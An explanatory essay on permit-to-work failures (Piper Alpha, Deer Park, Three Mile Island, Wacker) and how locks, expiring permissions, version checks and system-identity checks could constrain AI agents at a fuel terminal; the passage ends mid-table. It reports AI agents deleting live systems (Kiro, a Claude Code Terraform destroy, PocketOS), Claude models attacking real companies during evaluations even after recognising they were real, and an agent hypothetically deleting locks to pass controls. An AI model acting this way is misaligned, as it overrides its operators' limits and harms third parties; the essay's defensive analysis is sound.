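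The lawyers for the Crown considered other explanations. In one, methanol injection had fallen during the afternoon, allowing ice-like solids called hydrates to form in the pipes. The hydrates stopped pump B and then blocked the pipe downstream of pump B's relief valve, which failed when the operators tried to restart the pump. The Crown thought this technically feasible, but it needed a complicated chain of events and the survivors' evidence pointed against it. In another explanation, condensate vapour ignited inside pump A's relief pipework and dislodged a flange the crew had fitted correctly.

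If hydrates caused the leak, the confusion over pump A's permits did not cause the explosion. But the permit system would still have allowed the operators to prepare a pump for service with its relief valve missing.

In a 2018 speech, Cullen described the leak at the blind flange without saying it was only the most likely cause. His listeners didn't need the qualification, but anyone who knew the inquiry only from the speech would think its evidence was stronger than it was.

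### Whether following the rules would have been enough

JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, argues that the leak would never have occurred if the platform's permit system had been implemented properly. The written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the job together and sign off the permit. A joint inspection that evening would probably have shown an operator that the valve was missing.

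But the operators were busy with their own handovers at that time, so maintenance staff had got into the habit of signing permits and leaving them on a desk. Even if the day operator had inspected the job, the night operators would have learned about the valve only if the day operator told them or wrote it down. Cullen says Occidental had no set procedure for handovers and did little, if anything, to monitor them. Stricter compliance would have made the accident less likely, but the night shift would still have depended on an informal conversation.

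Occidental had already had a warning in September 1987, when a rigger died on the platform after the night shift improvised part of a lifting job without an additional permit or enough information from the day shift. According to Hansard (1990), the government prosecuted Occidental, which paid a fine. An internal board of inquiry investigated the death but did not examine the quality of the handover between the maintenance leaders.

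The Center for Chemical Process Safety says that management also assumed the permit system was working because the lead safety operator, who monitored it, reported no problems. Nobody checked independently, although a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at a headquarters meeting earlier that year. A terminal manager could make the same mistake with an AI assistant by treating a month without reported permit errors as evidence that no errors occurred.

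### What Cullen recommended

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that each operator prepare a safety case, a documented assessment showing how it identifies and controls major hazards. Operators would also have to audit what their staff actually did. Hansard's *Offshore Installations* records that Cullen thought a single standard permit system for the whole industry was neither necessary nor practicable.

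His more specific recommendations on permits closely match what went wrong. He recommends that crews lock and tag isolation valves, and that a permit and its isolations stay in force until the work is complete enough for the equipment to return to service. He also recommends that sites display all issued permits systematically, so operators can see which equipment is unavailable.

A lock for the coupling job alone might not have been enough on Piper Alpha. The supervisors who signed off that job's permit knew of no other reason to keep pump A out of service, so they could have removed the lock too. The relief valve crew needed to put a separate lock on the pump, even though they were working a floor above it. The operators would then have found a lock that pump A's permit didn't explain, and would have had to find out whose it was.

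### A lock that the worker holds

When the fitter puts a padlock on P-101's breaker and keeps the key, nobody can restore power without finding the fitter or cutting the lock. Software can copy part of this. The terminal's database could hold an entry saying "P-101 locked by J. Ellis, seal change", and the pump's control program could reject any start command while the entry exists.

A software lock stops only the programs that check for it. If the terminal relied on instructing its agents to check for locks before starting a pump, an agent that failed to check would start a locked pump. The check should therefore be in the pump controller, the last program a start command passes through. Even then, a person could close the breaker by hand, so the fitter still needs the padlock.

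Programmers often make locks expire automatically, because a program that crashes while holding one could block everyone else indefinitely. That is sensible for a shared document, but it would be dangerous for P-101. If Ellis worked late and the lock expired at three o'clock, the pump could start with Ellis's hands inside it. A lock that protects a person should stay on until that person removes it or a supervisor has confirmed that the person is clear.

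### A permission that expires

Permission to start a pump can safely expire, because an expired permission leaves the pump stopped. At the terminal, it could work like this:

1. An agent asks to start P-101 for a ten-minute test, sending the petrol back to tank 12.
2. The shift supervisor checks the request and approves it until 14:30.
3. The software issues a permission that names the agent, the action, the pump, the route and the expiry time.
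4. The agent sends the start command with the permission attached.
5. The pump controller checks that the command matches the permission and that the time is before 14:30. If either check fails, it refuses.

The controller should use its own clock to decide whether an agent's permission is still valid. The agent shouldn't decide this itself, because the agents that Cheng and colleagues tested were poor at judging when elapsed time called for a fresh check.

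The permission must also specify whether the work has to start or finish before the expiry time. A ten-minute test that starts at 14:29 will still be running when the permission expires at 14:30. If the supervisor approved the test because an operator could stand by the pump until 14:30, the permission needs to cover the whole test, so the latest start is 14:20.

### A write that requires an unchanged record

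At revalidation, a person checks whether the plant has changed since the last signature. Software can make the narrower check of whether its own records have changed by giving each record a version number that rises with every change.

Suppose an agent reads the record for pump P-101 at version 57 and plans a test run. To reserve the pump, it sends the instruction "reserve P-101 if the record is still at version 57". If the version matches, the database saves the reservation and raises the version to 58. If somebody has changed the record, the database saves nothing and returns an error showing that the agent's information is out of date. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency control.

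The database has to compare the numbers and save the change in one indivisible operation. If these were separate steps, two agents could both pass the comparison before either saved its change, and the second reservation would overwrite the first.

A version number also catches changes that a comparison of values would miss. Suppose P-101 was isolated at 22:00, had its power restored at 02:00 and was isolated again at 06:00. The recorded state is "isolated" at both 22:00 and 06:00, but the second crew may have shut different valves. The version number has gone up by two, so the database would reject a plan based on the first isolation.

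### Two agents plan to restart P-101

Suppose the terminal lets two agents send start commands to the pump controller. The loading agent's task is to fill tankers at bay 3, and the maintenance agent's task is to test the new seal by pumping petrol back to tank 12.

| Time | What happens | What stops the error |
|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | The loading agent sends a start command because its morning plan says the pump will be ready at one. The fitter is still working on the pump. | The fitter's lock. The controller refuses the command, and the padlock would keep the motor dead if the controller failed. |
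| 13:55 | The fitter has removed the lock and handed the pump back. Both agents have read version 57 and planned different routes. The maintenance agent reserves the pump, and the loading agent tries to do so a second later. | The version check. The first reservation raises the record to version 58, so the database rejects the second. |
| 14:50 | The maintenance agent has permission to run the test before 14:30 but was busy with another job. It sends the start command late, after the operator standing by has left. | The expiry time. The controller refuses, and the agent has to ask for a new permission. |
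| 15:05 | The agent has a new permission. A contractor has just opened the casing drain to take a sample and told nobody. | Nothing. There is no lock, the permission is valid and the record has not changed. The pump starts and petrol runs out of the drain. |

The reservation at 13:55 changes the database, but the pump starts some time later, and somebody could record a new fault in between. The start command should therefore include the version number that the reservation created, and the controller should reject the command if the record has changed since then.

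An agent could also defeat the version check by accident. After the rejection, the loading agent might read the new number and resend its old reservation with "57" changed to "58". The number would match, even though the agent had planned as if nobody else wanted the pump. The software should make the agent plan again from the new record and reject overlapping reservations whatever their version number.

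### What the checks miss

The version check misses the open drain at 15:05 because it detects only changes entered in the record since the agent read it. A pass therefore shows only that nobody has recorded a change, which on a busy site is much weaker evidence of the plant's condition than an inspection.

The check can also be made against the wrong record. If Piper Alpha had used version numbers, removing the relief valve would probably have changed the valve's record but not pump A's. A start command checked only against the pump's record would have passed. To catch the change, the command would have had to name the current version of every record the start depended on, including the relief valve's. Somebody would have had to list those dependencies beforehand, and the two permits suggest that nobody on the platform had.

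The same problem arises in simultaneous operations, where separate jobs can endanger each other, because a job may depend on equipment not named on its own permit.

An expiry time also does not show that conditions will hold until then. Suppose a supervisor had seen the lock on P-101 at 22:00 and issued a permission to open the casing, valid for twelve hours. The electricians restored the power four hours later, but the permission would still have had three hours left when the fitter arrived at 07:00. A two-hour limit would have forced a new check before the fitter started, but it would also have required six approvals in twelve hours instead of one, and a supervisor with that many to sign might stop inspecting the equipment.

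For the open drain, the terminal would need a premise check, which confirms just before acting that the facts behind the plan still hold. A person at the pump could do this, or a sensor on the drain valve if there is one.

### Permission wider than the task

An agent with current information can still cause damage if its permission covers much more than the job. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, use to track their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times and Amazon have given different accounts of the cause.

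The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

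Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users change the default.

The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

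In both accounts of the December outage, the engineer's access was wider than it should have been. Amazon's public rebuttal doesn't mention the reported deletion, so it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose it. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is ideal evidence. Neither account suggests that Kiro was working from stale information.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have deleted the environment. But giving an agent unnecessary access is riskier because, unlike a script, it may choose a method that nobody had in mind when they approved the task. An engineer asked to fix a fault would probably see deleting the whole system as a different job and ask first.

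AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder suggests that this change casts doubt on the claim of user error. That inference is weak, because a company might well add a second reviewer after an ordinary mistake with access controls.

A permit limits this risk by describing the work and its limits. "Change the seal on P-101" allows a fitter to do much less than "work on P-101 and associated pipework". Broad wording was also a problem at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas, where workers opened the wrong pipe in 2024. The agent's permission should be just as narrow, allowing it to start a specific pump, by a specific route, before a specific time.

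The terminal's agents also need their own accounts. If the maintenance agent used the shift supervisor's login, it could delete the fitter's lock from the database, extend its own permission or edit the record that the version check relies on. An agent trying to finish a test run might do any of these to get past the controls. Its account should let it request a start but not approve one, and the person who approves the start should see the exact command the agent will send. A reviewer might approve a request described as "restore the service", but would be more likely to stop it if they saw that the command began by deleting the system.

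## Making sure the record matches the equipment

A permit can describe a small job precisely and still lead to an accident if the fitter opens the pump next to the one named. A record can also mislead if it includes a command but not the result. If the assistant writes "valve 9 open" as soon as it sends the command to open valve 9, the note will be wrong whenever the valve sticks.

### Two flanges five feet apart

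On 10 October 2024, contractors at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas opened the wrong pipe and released more than 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. Two workers died. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), the refinery's Amine Unit had two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7. ARU6 was empty for maintenance while ARU7 kept running. In one place their pipes ran five feet apart, and neither had a label.

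On the night of 8 October, a crew from the contractor Repcon began installing 15 blinds (metal plates that block a pipe) in ARU6. Refinery operators marked the locations with orange-and-blue tags, hanging 14 on the blinds. Blind 407 was hard to reach, so they hung its tag on the railing of the platform above. The crew also put unlocked red locking devices on the flanges, the bolted joints where the blinds sat. The rules required these devices in the neighbouring Sulfur Unit, where the crew had been working. Nobody had asked for them in ARU6, and the operator there did not know about them.

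The Sulfur Unit had been completely shut down, emptied and isolated since 6 October. On the morning of the accident, the refinery moved four boilermakers (workers who build and repair pressure vessels) from that unit to the Amine Unit to remove the blinds. At 8:18 a.m. an operator issued one permit for all 15 blinds. He walked the crew through the unit and showed them that the pipes at the first 13 blinds were empty. He did not check the last two, which were in the hydrogen sulfide piping, because he expected to be there when the crew opened them.

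The operator watched the crew remove 12 blinds, then left to do other work while the crew carried on. At about 3:30 p.m. he finished his shift, briefed his replacement and went home. Two of the boilermakers then prepared to remove Blind 407, wearing masks with their own air supply. They took off their gas detectors, which the refinery did not require with those masks. They did not see the tag on the railing above them, but they saw an unlocked locking device on the ARU7 flange and began to unbolt the flange.

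At 4:23 p.m. the flange burst open. One boilermaker escaped down a ladder, and the other died near the top of it. The wind carried the gas into the Sulfur Unit, where it killed a worker from another contractor about 250 feet away. Thirteen more workers went to medical facilities. Emergency crews took nearly an hour to stop the leak.

### Who believed what

The people involved were relying on different beliefs, and only some of these had ever been true.

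| Who | Belief | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boilermakers | This unit is shut down and its pipes are empty. | It was true of the Sulfur Unit. It became wrong when they moved to the Amine Unit that morning. |
| Boilermakers | An unlocked locking device shows which flange to open. | This was never a rule, though it had helped them find earlier blinds. It failed at the ARU7 flange. |
| Foreman | An operator has to be present only for the first opening of the morning. | It was never true. |
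| Day operator | I will be there when the crew opens the hydrogen sulfide piping. | It was wrong by the time he left the refinery, soon after 3:30 p.m. |
| Planners of the Sulfur Unit work | People there do not need respirators. | It was right about that unit's own pipes all day. It became wrong when gas arrived from next door. |

The boilermakers told investigators that they thought they were still on the shutdown job. Their belief went out of date when they moved from the Sulfur Unit to the Amine Unit, without any change to the plant. An expiry time would not necessarily have caught this, and neither would a version number on the Sulfur Unit's records, which were still accurate. The move should have triggered a new briefing. The foreman knew that the Amine Unit was partly running, and the refinery relied on him to tell the crew.

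That mistake also made other clues seem unimportant. In the Sulfur Unit, the refinery put "Active Line" tags on any pipe that still held hazardous material, so the crew assumed that a pipe without a tag was empty. In the Amine Unit, a missing tag gave no information about what a pipe held. The ARU7 blind was visibly in its open position, a sign that the pipe was in use. The surviving boilermaker could later identify the positions of similar blinds correctly from photographs, but on the day he had been looking for locking devices.

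It is less clear how a locking device came to be on the ARU7 pipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls the device misplaced. Repcon had installed and removed blinds on ARU7 the week before, so somebody may have left it there after that job.

### Too many marks and an unclear instruction

The drawing available to the crew showed Blind 407 on a pipe that was not connected to anything. It also placed the blind beside Blind 408, which was actually several yards away and reached from a different platform. A worker who trusted the drawing could have mistaken the two neighbouring flanges for 407 and 408.

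The correct flange still had a mark on it from when the night crew installed the blinds. Under the marking system used during the shutdown, an operator, a maintenance worker and the person opening a flange were each supposed to add part of a circled X. But no rule required anyone to erase old marks, and one operator asked investigators how anybody could tell which marks were current when all the flanges already had them.

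The refinery had a better system for cutting pipes. An operator and a coordinator showed the crew where to cut, the crew marked the spot with orange tape, and operations staff and the crew both signed it. The refinery could issue the permit only after these steps. The same steps would have worked for opening a flange, but the procedure did not require them.

The permit did contain an instruction that could have stopped the job: "Ops present for each break", where a break means opening a pipe. It was a poor hold point because the operator, the foreman and the boilermakers could each read it differently. The operator recalled also telling the foreman to call somebody before the crew opened the hydrogen sulfide piping. The foreman thought the permit's instruction covered only the first break that morning and that he had permission to continue. The boilermakers thought the permit covered all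 15 blinds.

The refinery's own rules called for separate permits when jobs had different hazards. If the last two blinds had been on a second permit, the crew would have had to go back to an operator before starting them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the operator would then probably have been present and identified the right flange. This seems fair, because the crew would have needed a new signature to continue instead of having to remember a line on a permit issued eight hours earlier.

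The permit also indicated that somebody had reviewed conflicts with other work, but nobody had filled in the form for that review. One operator told investigators that people probably often ticked the box without thinking. A proper review could have led the refinery to postpone the job until fewer people were working downwind.

### No standard for marking what to open

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no industry standard, beyond the rules for locks and isolation tags, for marking the equipment that a crew is about to open. It describes two similar accidents in 2025. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, operators hung a tag beside the correct flange, but the contractors had not learned the site's tagging system and opened a different flange. The resulting fire lasted three days.

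At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, the permit correctly named part RD-217N, but operators had emptied the pipe around its twin, RD-217S, and tagged that part instead. The workers followed the permit and opened the pipe at RD-217N, which was full of chlorine, and one employee was seriously hurt.

Following the paperwork would therefore have failed at Olin, and following the tag would have failed at Deer Park if a crew had mistaken an old mark for a new one. A crew needs to stop whenever the permit, the tag and the state of the equipment don't agree. At Olin, nobody walked to the equipment with the workers before they started, so the workers had no good opportunity to notice the mismatch.

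The Board recommends that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers write guidelines for marking equipment before opening it, including a way to remove the marks afterwards. It tells the refinery to label the pipes in ARU6 and ARU7, and to brief every worker who moves into or out of a fully isolated unit. It also wants regular audits of whether staff follow the written procedures.

The Board made no recommendation to the refinery about identifying blinds, because the refinery had already changed its method. The equipment's owner and the worker who will open the flange must now both sign a tag hanging directly on the blind. Anyone who takes over must sign it too.

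The Board cites a Joint Commission study of surgery on the wrong patient or body part as evidence that marking standards work. Participating organisations reduced the number of cases with an identifiable risk of such mistakes by 46% to 63%, depending on the stage of care. The number of actual wrong-site operations may not have fallen by as much. Still, a common marking system costs little compared with the accidents at these three plants.

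### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The Deer Park crew had identified the wrong pipe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators looked at an indicator for the right valve, but it could not show whether the valve had closed.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries away heat. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light "showed only that the signal had been sent" to close it.

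The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* explains that cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours and the fuel began to overheat. The operators did not replace the lost water, because their instruments indicated that the valve was closed and that too much water was going in.

Some other readings indicated a leak. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, water was collecting in the reactor building, and the coolant pressure was falling, according to BTW Media. The operators stopped the leak after about two hours and 22 minutes by closing another valve in the same line.

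The light was only part of the cause, and the operators did not simply ignore the evidence. A second misleading indication, of too much water, seemed to confirm what the light showed. The President's Commission also found that the operators' training had left them unprepared. But a direct reading of the valve's position would have contradicted the water indication from the start.

### Giving each item one name

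An AI agent at the fuel terminal could make either kind of mistake. To avoid the Deer Park kind, it needs names that can each refer to only one thing.

"P-101" names a position in the plant, not the specific equipment installed there. The electricians have just fitted a new motor there, but notes about the old motor's single power supply are still filed under P-101. The record should therefore include the motor's serial number as well as the position. It should also specify whether it describes the real pump or the copy of P-101 in the operators' training simulator.

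The name in the database also has to match a label on the equipment. The electrician could scan a code on the breaker before reporting its state, which would catch a typing error like "P-102". A scan wouldn't reveal that the labels were on the wrong breakers, but the usual trial start after locking off would.

Commands also need to name what they will change. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing a live database in February 2026 to a command that did not name what it would delete. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud equipment such as servers and databases. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever the current state file lists.

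Grigorev had moved to a new computer without copying the state file, so Terraform found no record of his existing system and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was working, he copied the old state file across so the agent could compare the two.

The agent replaced the new file with the old one and later ran "destroy". The command deleted the live platform for Grigorev's online courses, including a database holding two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev did not intervene because the agent had said that Terraform should remove the duplicates since Terraform had created them, and this sounded sensible. AWS restored the data about 24 hours later.

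The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune blamed for the accident, explains only the duplicates. The deletion happened after the missing state file was restored. That file correctly described the live system, so a command meant for the duplicates deleted the live system when it used the file as its list.

Grigorev took the blame, and now reviews each plan and runs destructive commands himself. He could also have had the agent list the items to delete, with software rejecting the command if the list included anything other than the approved duplicates. Likewise, the terminal should accept a command like "start P-101" from an agent but not "start the selected pump", because somebody may have selected another pump since the agent last looked.

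### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

Even a precise name can lead an agent to the wrong system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find hidden information by breaking into another computer. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

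In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Checking the name alone would not have revealed the mistake.

The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. In all four runs of that test, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it did not stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

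In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the computers' clocks read 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment. The date was correct, but the model may have been relying on an outdated idea of the year, since a model's training data ends some time before people use the model.

In the third incident, a newer research model had already broken into its target when it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models are safer in this respect.

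Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. These cases are unusual because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its released models. An assistant that drafts permits has no such orders, but it could be just as wrong about where it is if its instructions describe a simulator and its commands reach the real plant.

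The terminal therefore can't rely on the agent's instructions to establish which system it is using. A safer check would work like this:

1. The real pump controller and the training simulator each have a fixed identity that agents cannot edit.
2. The agent's permission names the one it may use.
3. Before the agent sends a command, separate software reads the identity of the system that will receive it.
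4. If the identity differs from the permission, or there is no answer, the software blocks the command.

The software should repeat the check whenever the agent changes tasks or connects to another system, just as the Deer Park crew needed a new briefing when they changed units. It should also treat an unidentified system as live.

Separate passwords for the test and live systems would add protection if the check failed. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking how its command would affect other environments. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action.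 The company's founder also said that the agent's credentials worked across environments, which is easier to confirm. An agent with a password only for the test system could have made the same guess without reaching the live database.

### Reading the result of a command

To avoid the kind of mistake made at Three Mile Island, an agent has to read the state of the equipment after each command. Suppose the night crew tells the assistant to divert the petrol delivery to tank 14 by opening valve 9 and shutting valve 7. The assistant can then find out several things about valve 9.

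| Reading | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The controller replies "OK". | The controller accepted the command. | The valve may not have moved. |
| A switch on the valve reads "open". | The valve's moving parts reached the open position. | The switch may be faulty, or something else may be blocking the pipe. |
| The level in tank 14 is rising. | Liquid is entering the tank. | It may be coming from another line, or the gauge may be wrong. |

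The last two readings together are stronger evidence than either alone, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. The assistant also needs to check valve 7, since tank 12 would keep filling if that valve stuck open.

The agent has to allow time for the result to appear. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer of the cloud hosting company Railway complained that every attempt to delete a storage volume (a kind of virtual disk) reported success, yet the volume still appeared. One of the attempts had worked, but Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the deletion was a mistake, and the volume remained visible during that time.

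An agent in that position might send the command again, or try a more drastic one. The terminal's software should instead show "ordered, not confirmed" until the expected reading arrives or a set time runs out, perhaps two minutes for a motorised valve. If the time runs out, the state becomes "unknown" and an operator has to investigate.

Commands should also specify the state the operator wants. "Open valve 9" does no harm if the valve is already open, but if the agent twice sent a command to switch the valve to its other position, the second command would shut the valve again.

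Some results can't be corrected after an agent reads them. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the command. An agent that checked the result would have learned only that the data was gone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, reports that the company recovered the database and extended its 48-hour delay to these commands. No such delay is possible for petrol flowing from an open drain, so reading the result can't replace the premise check before the pump starts.

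## Passing on changes in the middle of a shift

The electricians restored P-101's power at 2 a.m. and the next shift handover was at 6 a.m., so even a perfect handover would have left the assistant's notes out of date for four hours. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Shift Handover After Buncefield*, argue that the process industries concentrate too much on handover between shifts, when communication within a shift, and between shift crews and day staff or managers, is equally critical. At Buncefield, communication also failed between the shift crews and the people who ran maintenance and operations.

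Twelve-hour shifts let a crew finish more maintenance before going home. But crews that change over at seven in the morning and seven in the evening rarely meet the day staff, so they rely more on logs. At the terminal, the night operator leaves at six, an hour before the fitter arrives.

### Two crews on one platform

On 13 November 2020, simultaneous operations at Wacker Polysilicon's plant in Charleston, Tennessee, exposed one contractor's workers to the hazards of another contractor's job. Both crews were on a platform about 70 feet up, with one staircase. Three pipefitters were there to tighten bolts on a heat exchanger containing hydrogen chloride, a corrosive gas. Four insulators were working nearby, and nobody had told them about the pipefitters' job.

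CSB's *Equipment Fracture and Fatal Hydrogen Chloride Release at Wacker Polysilicon North America* (2023) reports that the same Wacker employee signed both permits, three days apart, but considered the hazards of each job separately. Two other employees, one for each crew, then inspected the platform at different times, and each found nobody else working there. Both observations were accurate until the second crew arrived.

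Someone might have noticed the clash on the permit board. But during the pandemic, Wacker had begun keeping some permits on the area manager's desk to reduce crowding in the control room, and it had no system for tracking which permits were where. The CSB could not determine where these two permits were.

When the insulators saw the pipefitters in chemical suits and respirators, they asked whether they could stay. A pipefitter said they could, because the crew wasn't working with chemicals. But nobody on the platform had assessed the risk of tightening bolts on live equipment, and Wacker's permit didn't cover that risk either, because nobody meant to open a pipe.

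Just after ten, an apprentice used a wrench set to 40 foot-pounds on bolts for which the manufacturer specified 15. The heat exchanger cracked, and within 15 seconds a white cloud filled the area and cut the workers off from the staircase. Three insulators tried to climb down the outside of the structure and fell. One died and the other two suffered serious injuries. The leak stopped after about three minutes, and the four workers who had stayed on the platform walked down.

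The CSB lists poor coordination and the single staircase among the reasons the accident was so severe, though better coordination wouldn't have stopped the apprentice from overtightening the bolts. If the insulators had known about the job, they could have postponed their own work or worn protective suits.

### How sites keep jobs apart

Most guidance on simultaneous operations comes from the offshore industry, which developed it after Piper Alpha. The CSB found no American code or regulation covering such operations during maintenance at onshore chemical plants, apart from rules for confined spaces. It collected good practice from several bodies, including three measures that would have helped at Wacker.

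A shared board puts every permit in one place. HSE wants one competent person to coordinate the permits and have an overview of all the work, planned and under way. A map can be better than a list, because two permits may cover different equipment a few feet apart. The map also has to show height, since Piper Alpha's missing relief valve was a floor above its pump.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety recommends that an area authority, such as a shift supervisor, inspect the area and consider the other work there before issuing a permit. At Wacker, any available specialist could sign a permit, whether or not they knew about the other work in the area.

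The Center also recommends a matrix of which jobs may go on together. For the fuel terminal, part of it might look like this.

| Job under way | Job about to start | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sampling at tank 14 | Filling tank 14 | Sampling stops. The flow starts only when the sampler is clear of the tank. |
| Welding beside the pumps | Opening P-101's casing | Welding stops, because petrol vapour could escape from the casing. |
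| Seal change on P-101 | Rotation test on P-101 | The test waits until the fitter is clear and has removed the lock. |
| Seal change on P-101 | Painting at tank 12 | Both may go on. The painters learn where the pump work is. |

The matrix must also cover jobs that aren't side by side, because the gas at Deer Park killed a worker in the next unit. It works only if the area authority hears when a job starts, stops or changes. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) similarly advises that site leaders building data centres, where construction overlaps with the testing of electrical equipment, should assign someone to communicate each change. At the terminal, that person could be whoever closes a breaker.

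Wacker has since acted on the recommendation to set up a programme for simultaneous operations. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2024) lists that recommendation as closed and acceptably completed.

### Reaching an agent that is already working

An operator writing a permit can still hear an alarm or a colleague's shout, but a language model normally takes in nothing new while it is writing. New information reaches it only if the agent looks something up, or if the software adds a message before the next call to the model or stops the current call.

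How long a message waits depends on the software. The smartphone simulation in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) delivers any waiting notifications before every call to the model. *Agensh* (2026), a system for running up to 1,024 agents, holds new events until the agent has finished its current turn, which may include many calls.

On the night described earlier, the assistant starts on the permits at 1:45. The electrician's message arrives at 2:10. The assistant reaches P-101's permit at 2:30 and finishes the last permit at 3:00.

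| How the assistant gets news | When it gets the message | P-101's draft permit |
|---|---|---|
| It rereads the log every hour, on the hour. | 3:00 | Already written from the old state |
| The software sends it events at the end of each turn. | 3:00 | Already written from the old state |
| The software sends it events before each call to the model. | Probably within a minute or two | Can use the new state |
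| The software stops the model and inserts the message. | 2:10 | Can use the new state, but the work in progress at 2:10 may be lost |

Rereading on a schedule is simple, but the agent's information can be out of date for as long as the interval between checks. The agent can also miss something that appears and disappears within that interval. *AOHP* (2026), an operating system design for phone agents, stores pop-up notices because they often disappear before an agent checks the screen. Hourly checks could miss a brief restoration of P-101's power, unless the assistant compared version numbers.

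Frequent checks shorten the delay but can require a lot of processing. If every check stays in the conversation, the model has to process all the earlier ones again each time. Ten checks then involve processing about 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as much text as one, and a hundred involve about 5,050 times as much.

*The Agent Board* (2026) measured token use in a simulation of an agent waiting for a remote job to finish. Simple polling (checking repeatedly) used 273 tokens for a ten-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour one. Polling that kept no history used 11,881 for the longer job. In the proposed alternative, the agent leaves a note on a board and stops, and a second model wakes it when a matching event arrives. This used about 920 tokens however long the job lasted, which was more than polling used for the short job but far less than it used for the long one. However, the board held only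 four tasks, and a terminal that logged thousands of events a night would need computation to match each of them.

Agents are also poor at choosing how long to wait. In *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor for changes, some agents had a "sleep" tool and others a "wait_for" tool. Those with "sleep" often slept for only five or ten seconds, or not at all. With GPT-5.4, the median task cost 5.1 times as much with "sleep" as with "wait_for", and the agents with "wait_for" did at least as well at completing tasks.

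Subscription, in which the software sends the agent an event when something changes, avoids most of this cost. It has other weaknesses:

- Somebody has to choose which events matter. Gaia2's standard setting filters out low-priority notifications, and a terminal that did the same might class a breaker as low priority.
- The connection can drop. Agensh fetches the messages an agent missed and gives each event its own number, so that the agent doesn't process one twice.
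- An agent may read a record before somebody has finished changing it. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a system for robots, warns of this risk in moving from polling to events. The assistant might read "breaker closed" before the electrician has saved "no locks fitted".
- A silent change produces no event. Ren and Zhang call this "trigger blindness".

Forced interruption is the fastest method and the most disruptive. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) notes that some chat programs already do it, either by closing the model's unfinished text and adding the new message or by discarding the work and starting again. Neither approach cancels a command the agent has already sent. If the software stops an agent after it has opened valve 9 but before it has shut valve 7, petrol may be flowing into both tanks. The software should therefore read the state of both valves before the agent continues.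 It makes sense to interrupt only for changes that could make the agent's next action dangerous, and to send other changes between calls.

An interruption's content also affects what the agent must do next. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents with additions, revisions and retractions mid-task. An addition leaves the earlier work valid, but a retraction ("cancel the transfer to tank 14") may require the agent to undo steps it has already taken.

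### Tests in which the world keeps changing

In most tests of agents, nothing changes unless the agent acts. Froger and colleagues at Meta built Gaia2 to test agents in an environment that also changes on its own. It simulates a phone with twelve apps, such as email and a calendar, and its clock keeps running while the model generates a response. In one "adaptability" task, the user is due to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In one "time" task, the agent messages colleagues about a cab and must order it if nobody replies within three minutes.

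The table gives the percentage of tasks that three models completed. "Execution" tasks require a long series of changes but no reaction to events.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Time, with thinking time removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
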